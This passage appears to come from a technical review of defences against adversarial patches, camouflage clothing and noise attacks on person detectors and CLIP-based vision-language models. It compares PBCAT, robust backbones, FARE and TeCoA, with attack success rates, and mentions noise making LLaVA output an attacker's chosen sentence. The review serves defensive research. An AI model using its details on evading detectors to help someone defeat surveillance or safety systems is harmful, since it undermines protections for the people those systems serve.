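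For patches and camouflage, each published study covers only part of the comparison between models before and after fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues attacked only one version of each model. Cools and colleagues had no baseline from before fine-tuning for their Vision Transformers, because a backbone without an output layer can't classify whether a person is present. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared their fine-tuned VLMs with conventional networks, not with the same VLMs before fine-tuning. Results on natural shift can't fill this gap, just as a test with ordinary noise can't replace one with an optimised pattern.

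An open-vocabulary detector would suit the missing experiment because it can detect people both before and after fine-tuning. The researcher would optimise one patch against the original model and another against the fine-tuned one, then test both patches on both models. If each model failed on 60% of images with its own patch and on 20% with the other's, fine-tuning would have changed which patch works but not how hard the model is to attack. If instead the fine-tuned model failed on 80% with its own patch and the original on 50% with its own, fine-tuning would have made the model easier to attack.

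The researcher should test both models on the same images, with the usual gray square as a control. The researcher could also average the two models' weights and attack the result, which would require no further training. Wortsman and colleagues found that this averaging improved accuracy under natural distribution shifts, but nobody seems to have tested it against a patch.

### When the fine-tuned model still does better

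Even if fine-tuning makes a model easier to attack, the fine-tuned model may still find more objects during an attack. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the clean scores of the original and fine-tuned models, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of those scores that they keep under attack. The fine-tuned model has the higher score under attack whenever

$$c_1r_1>c_0r_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{r_1}{r_0}>\frac{c_0}{c_1}.$$

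This condition is easy to meet on specialised tasks. Grounding DINO averaged 20.0 AP zero-shot on a collection of specialised datasets and 70.7 after full training, so $c_0/c_1$ is 0.28. If the original kept half its score under attack, the fine-tuned version would need to keep just over 14% of its own to score higher.

*Roboflow100-VL* (2025) describes an even harder set of 100 specialised datasets, on which most models struggled to reach a mean AP of 10% without training or with only a few examples. A model with such low accuracy has almost no useful robustness to preserve. With a few training examples per class, a fine-tuned Grounding DINO beat every YOLO model in the comparison by more than 10%, so its broad pretraining still helped after fine-tuning, at least on clean images.

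Fine-tuning improves accuracy less on classes the pretrained model already knows, so a moderate loss of robustness would cancel the gain. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the smallest YOLO-World from 37.6 AP to 45.9, which makes $c_0/c_1$ equal to 0.82. If the original kept half its score under attack, the fine-tuned version would need to keep at least 41% of its own to score as well. Someone who only needs to detect people therefore has more reason to use a pretrained model without fine-tuning than someone who needs to identify types of armoured vehicle.

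## Training small detectors and CLIP to resist attacks

Broad pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both use pictures that nobody has attacked. Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked pictures. For a picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, the aim is to find the weights

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

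The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the model's error $L$ the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that error. The set $B$ of allowed changes determines what the model learns to resist. In most research, $B$ contains only faint noise, which can alter every colour value in the image by up to about 4 out of 255. A printed patch alters far fewer pixels but can change them completely.

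### How PBCAT attacks a detector during training

Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT* (ICCV 2025), put both kinds of change into the same training pictures. The software builds each attack in four steps:

1. It places a square patch at a random position near the centre of an object's box. The patch's side is 28% of the box's diagonal. Each object has a 50% chance of getting no patch, so the detector also trains on unpatched objects.
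2. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and calculates how strongly the detector's error responds to the pixels in each.
3. It keeps the 32 squares with the strongest response. The attack may change each colour value there by up to 64 out of 255.
4. It adds noise of up to 4 out of 255 across the whole image.

In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch is 63 pixels square and the strong changes cover a tenth of the box. The patch's position has to be random because a detector could otherwise learn to infer the box's edges from it.

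Adversarial training is usually slow because each weight update needs several attack steps first. PBCAT computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single pass and reuses each batch of images eight times, so it updates the attack and the detector together.

The faint noise was essential. When the researchers trained Faster R-CNN with square patches alone, it scored 35.4 AP under a patch attack, slightly less than with no defence (37.3). Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8. Selecting the most sensitive small squares mainly helped against patterned clothing. Doubling the side of the training patches made the detector weaker against both patches and clothing. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn anything from the picture.

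### Patches and whole garments

The main test used three white-box attacks on person detection. One was the patch that Thys and colleagues published in 2019. The other two cover a whole outfit. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the cloth, and AdvCaT imitates ordinary camouflage. The researchers pasted the patches into photographs and rendered the outfits on a 3D figure. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5. The noise rows are for detectors trained with an earlier form of adversarial training that has no patches.

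| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Noise | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
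| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT made all three detectors more resistant to all three attacks, though its training included no full outfits. The gains were uneven, however. FCOS gained only 4 points against the patch, and DN-DETR still did poorly against AdvTexture. A detector's good score against one garment is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

The researchers also attacked ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which hide or filter suspicious parts of the image. None scored above 6 AP against either outfit, and even training on noise did better. Against the patch, however, a defence called Jedi scored 64.4, compared with 56.1 for noise training. This contradicts Li, Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that noise training beats all ten defences.

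PBCAT seems to do little harm to accuracy on clean pictures. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 96.2 to 95.4 on photographs of people and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 on the rendered figures. But both sets contain only people, and the paper reports no score on clean pictures for the 80 classes of COCO, the dataset used to train the detector.

The physical evidence consists of four demonstration videos of people in printed outfits. The detector trained with PBCAT found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no count. The outfits came from the earlier attack studies, so nobody had optimised them against PBCAT.

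### Backbones pretrained on attacked pictures

PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained backbone, an idea from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). Li, Chen and Hu used a backbone pretrained on ImageNet with adversarial attacks, whereas earlier researchers used one with ordinary pretraining and introduced attacks only when training the full detector.

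The backbone learns from the same million or so labelled photographs as an ordinary one, but software attacks each photograph before the backbone learns from it. Unlike the broad pretraining of Grounding DINO or CLIP, this method needs no captions and no larger collection of pictures.

The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 on COCO. The white-box attack adds noise of up to 4 out of 255 and is aimed at the class labels.

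| Detector | Backbone pretraining | Detector training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | Adversarial | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | Adversarial | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | Ordinary | 60.9 | 1.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | Adversarial | 35.6 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | Adversarial | Adversarial | 46.6 | 25.2 |
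| DN-DETR | Ordinary | Ordinary | 61.9 | 0.2 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | Adversarial | 44.8 | 18.4 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial | Adversarial | 49.1 | 27.7 |

Changing the backbone's pretraining raised the attacked score by 7 to 9 points and the clean score by 4 to 11. The detector's design stayed the same, so this is close to a controlled test of pretraining. Adding ordinary pretraining data to GLIP, however, barely reduced its loss from borrowed noise. The two effects aren't directly comparable because the attacks and scores differ, but the kind of pretraining seems to matter more here than the amount.

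Adversarial training also lowered detectors' scores on clean COCO pictures by 13 to 14 points compared with ordinary training, even with the better backbone. PBCAT uses much the same training method, so it may cause a similar drop that its tests on detecting people don't show.

Later training can easily erase the backbone's robustness. On a smaller dataset, PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 under attack when the backbone learned at a tenth of the usual rate. At the full rate it scored 21.2, hardly better than the 20.0 it scored with an ordinary backbone, even though the detector was still training on attacked images. A different optimiser preserved most of the benefit at the full rate (29.0). Developers who fine-tune a robust detector on new images therefore need to retest its robustness.

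Li, Chen and Hu tested only faint noise, but PBCAT's comparison includes physical attacks on two noise-trained versions of Faster R-CNN. The version with a robust backbone scored 56.1 against the patch and 30.5 against AdvTexture, while the version without one scored 54.6 and 1.4. The robust backbone may matter most when the pattern covers the whole body, as in AdvTexture, although the two versions were also trained on different attacks.

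### One outfit against nine defences

A defence can score well because it was tested against a weak attack. Li, Chen and Hu retested a detector called AARD, which had a published score of 41.5 AP under attack. Its score fell to 0.7 AP when the attack took smaller steps within the same noise limit.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, similarly tested nine defences using printed clothes. LGS, IDBD, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard edit the picture before detection. FNC and APE suppress unusual features inside the network, and UDF surrounds the picture with a trained frame. The ninth defence is Li, Chen and Hu's noise training.

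The researchers optimised a texture on a rendered person, letting every point of the clothing take any colour. They shifted the texture slightly at each step, because printed clothes never sit on a body exactly as planned. They had the designs printed and sewn into shirts and trousers, which two men wore while turning in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if Faster R-CNN drew no "person" box with confidence and IoU both above 0.5.

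The table gives success rates for three of the outfits. The researchers optimised the last outfit jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained detector and FNC.

| Defence | Outfit made for the undefended detector | Outfit made for the adversarially trained detector | Joint outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
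| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |

The adversarially trained detector missed the wearer in 5.5% of frames when the outfit was designed to fool the undefended detector, and in 76.6% when it was designed to fool the adversarially trained detector itself. Testing with only the first outfit would have greatly overstated the detector's robustness. The low rate also serves as a control, showing that bold printed clothes alone don't hide a person from this detector.

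SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same rates as no defence. Both look for a patch and remove it, so they probably found none when the pattern covered the whole outfit.

The results also weaken the argument in *PBCAT* that digital tests are sufficient because printing usually makes attacks less effective. Jedi had the best digital score of the nine against the joint outfit, but only the fifth-best against the printed one. Zhang and colleagues think Jedi had benefited from unrealistic rendering.

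Nobody seems to have tested PBCAT against Zhang and colleagues' clothes, and it may score lower against them than the 56 to 60 AP it scored against other outfits. AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, while the texture on these clothes has no such restriction. In Zhang and colleagues' digital test, noise-trained Faster R-CNN scored 39.6 against AdvCaT and only 6.0 against the unrestricted texture. The two studies share several researchers, so ideally someone outside the group should test PBCAT against the clothes.

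### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Most work on adversarial training for large models concerns CLIP's image encoder, which many VLMs use. Training it from scratch on attacked images would take a great deal of compute, so researchers fine-tune the pretrained encoder instead. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces one method, FARE, and compares it with an earlier one, TeCoA.

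Let $\phi$ be the encoder in training, $\phi_0$ the original encoder, $z$ an attacked copy of the picture $x$, and $w_k$ the text vector for class $k$. For a picture of class $y$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,w_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,w_k)}},\qquad L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

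TeCoA trains CLIP to match an attacked picture to its correct class name. But it uses only ImageNet's class names, so matches with other words can deteriorate. It also doesn't constrain the length of the image vector. If training turned the vector (3, 4) into (6, 8), its cosine similarity with every text vector would stay the same, but a VLM that takes the image vector as input would receive numbers twice as large.

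FARE needs no labels or text. It trains the encoder to keep an attacked picture's vector close to the one that the original encoder gives the clean picture. The penalty is the squared distance between the two vectors, so a change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would be penalised by 25. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the vectors close also preserves the picture's match with text. If a vector of length 5 moves by 0.1, its cosine similarity with any text vector can change by at most 0.04. A VLM built on the original CLIP can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

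The table gives average classification accuracy. The number after each method is the noise limit used in training, out of 255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, noise of 2 | 13 others, noise of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
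| FARE, 4 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE preserved more of CLIP's general ability than TeCoA did, but accuracy still fell sharply on some kinds of images. The stronger version of FARE reduced accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%, which suggests that it may also perform poorly on aerial images.

The encoders also protected the VLM LLaVA. Noise made LLaVA output the attacker's chosen sentence in every trial with the original CLIP, but in none with either encoder trained at the higher limit.

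### From faint noise to patches

More recent results show that this protection is narrow. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied TeCoA and FARE to three other image-text models. They limited the training noise to 1 out of 255 to preserve clean performance. When the attack used noise of 4 out of 255 on photographs from the Flickr30k collection, the fine-tuned models failed slightly more often than the undefended ones. They were also worse at matching clean pictures with captions.

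*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested TeCoA and FARE encoders with universal patterns, each designed to work on many pictures and CLIP models. Both encoders resisted faint noise but not patches, which succeeded against FARE 88.8% to 99.9% of the time. Some of these failures may come from the patch covering the object, or from FARE's lower clean accuracy. Even so, with rates this high, there is little reason to expect noise training to protect CLIP from a printed patch.

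This differs from the results for detectors, where noise training alone raised Faster R-CNN's score under a patch from 37.3 to 56.1. The tests differ too much to show why. A patch on someone's chest leaves the head and legs for a detector to use, whereas CLIP condenses the whole picture into one vector, which a conspicuous patch may dominate.

Newer methods mostly try to preserve more of CLIP's ability. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that fine-tunes on image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet classes, and proposes another that uses the text encoder to limit how far the image features drift. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) warns that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less expressive, and advises against relying on it as the only defence.

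### What a user can do with each kind of model

Retraining a Faster R-CNN, FCOS or DN-DETR with PBCAT takes 38 to 48 hours on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards, according to the appendix of *PBCAT*. Noise training takes 26 to 34 hours. Both methods need a robust backbone and images with labelled boxes. Robust backbones are public for common designs like ResNet-50, but Li, Chen and Hu estimate that making a new one takes three or four times as long as ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

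PBCAT's need for an adversarially pretrained backbone excludes most of the small detectors people use. YOLO models have their own backbone designs, and Li, Zhu and colleagues left them out because no adversarially pretrained versions existed. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO too, but a user would first have to adversarially pretrain the backbone.

Fine-tuning CLIP with FARE takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Ready-made encoders are public, and a user whose VLM contains the original CLIP encoder can swap one in. The image encoder in newer VLMs has often been trained further, so a ready-made replacement won't fit, though Schlarmann and colleagues expect FARE to work on those encoders as well. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO don't contain a CLIP image encoder, so a robust version of it doesn't help them.

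PBCAT currently has the better evidence of resisting patterns absent from training. Besides the outfits, Li, Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of patch made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The ordinary detector scored 31.7 and 54.4 AP against them, and the PBCAT version scored 90.9 and 86.3. These transfer results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The PBCAT detector scored 77.6 against a patch made specifically for it.

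Researchers could train CLIP in the same way, because FARE's loss works with any set of allowed changes. They could replace the faint noise with PBCAT's mixture of strong patches and noise. *X-Transfer Attacks* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet explored training CLIP against several kinds of change at once. Researchers could then put the resulting encoder into a CLIP-based driving model such as Dolphins and test whether it withstands camouflage optimised against it.
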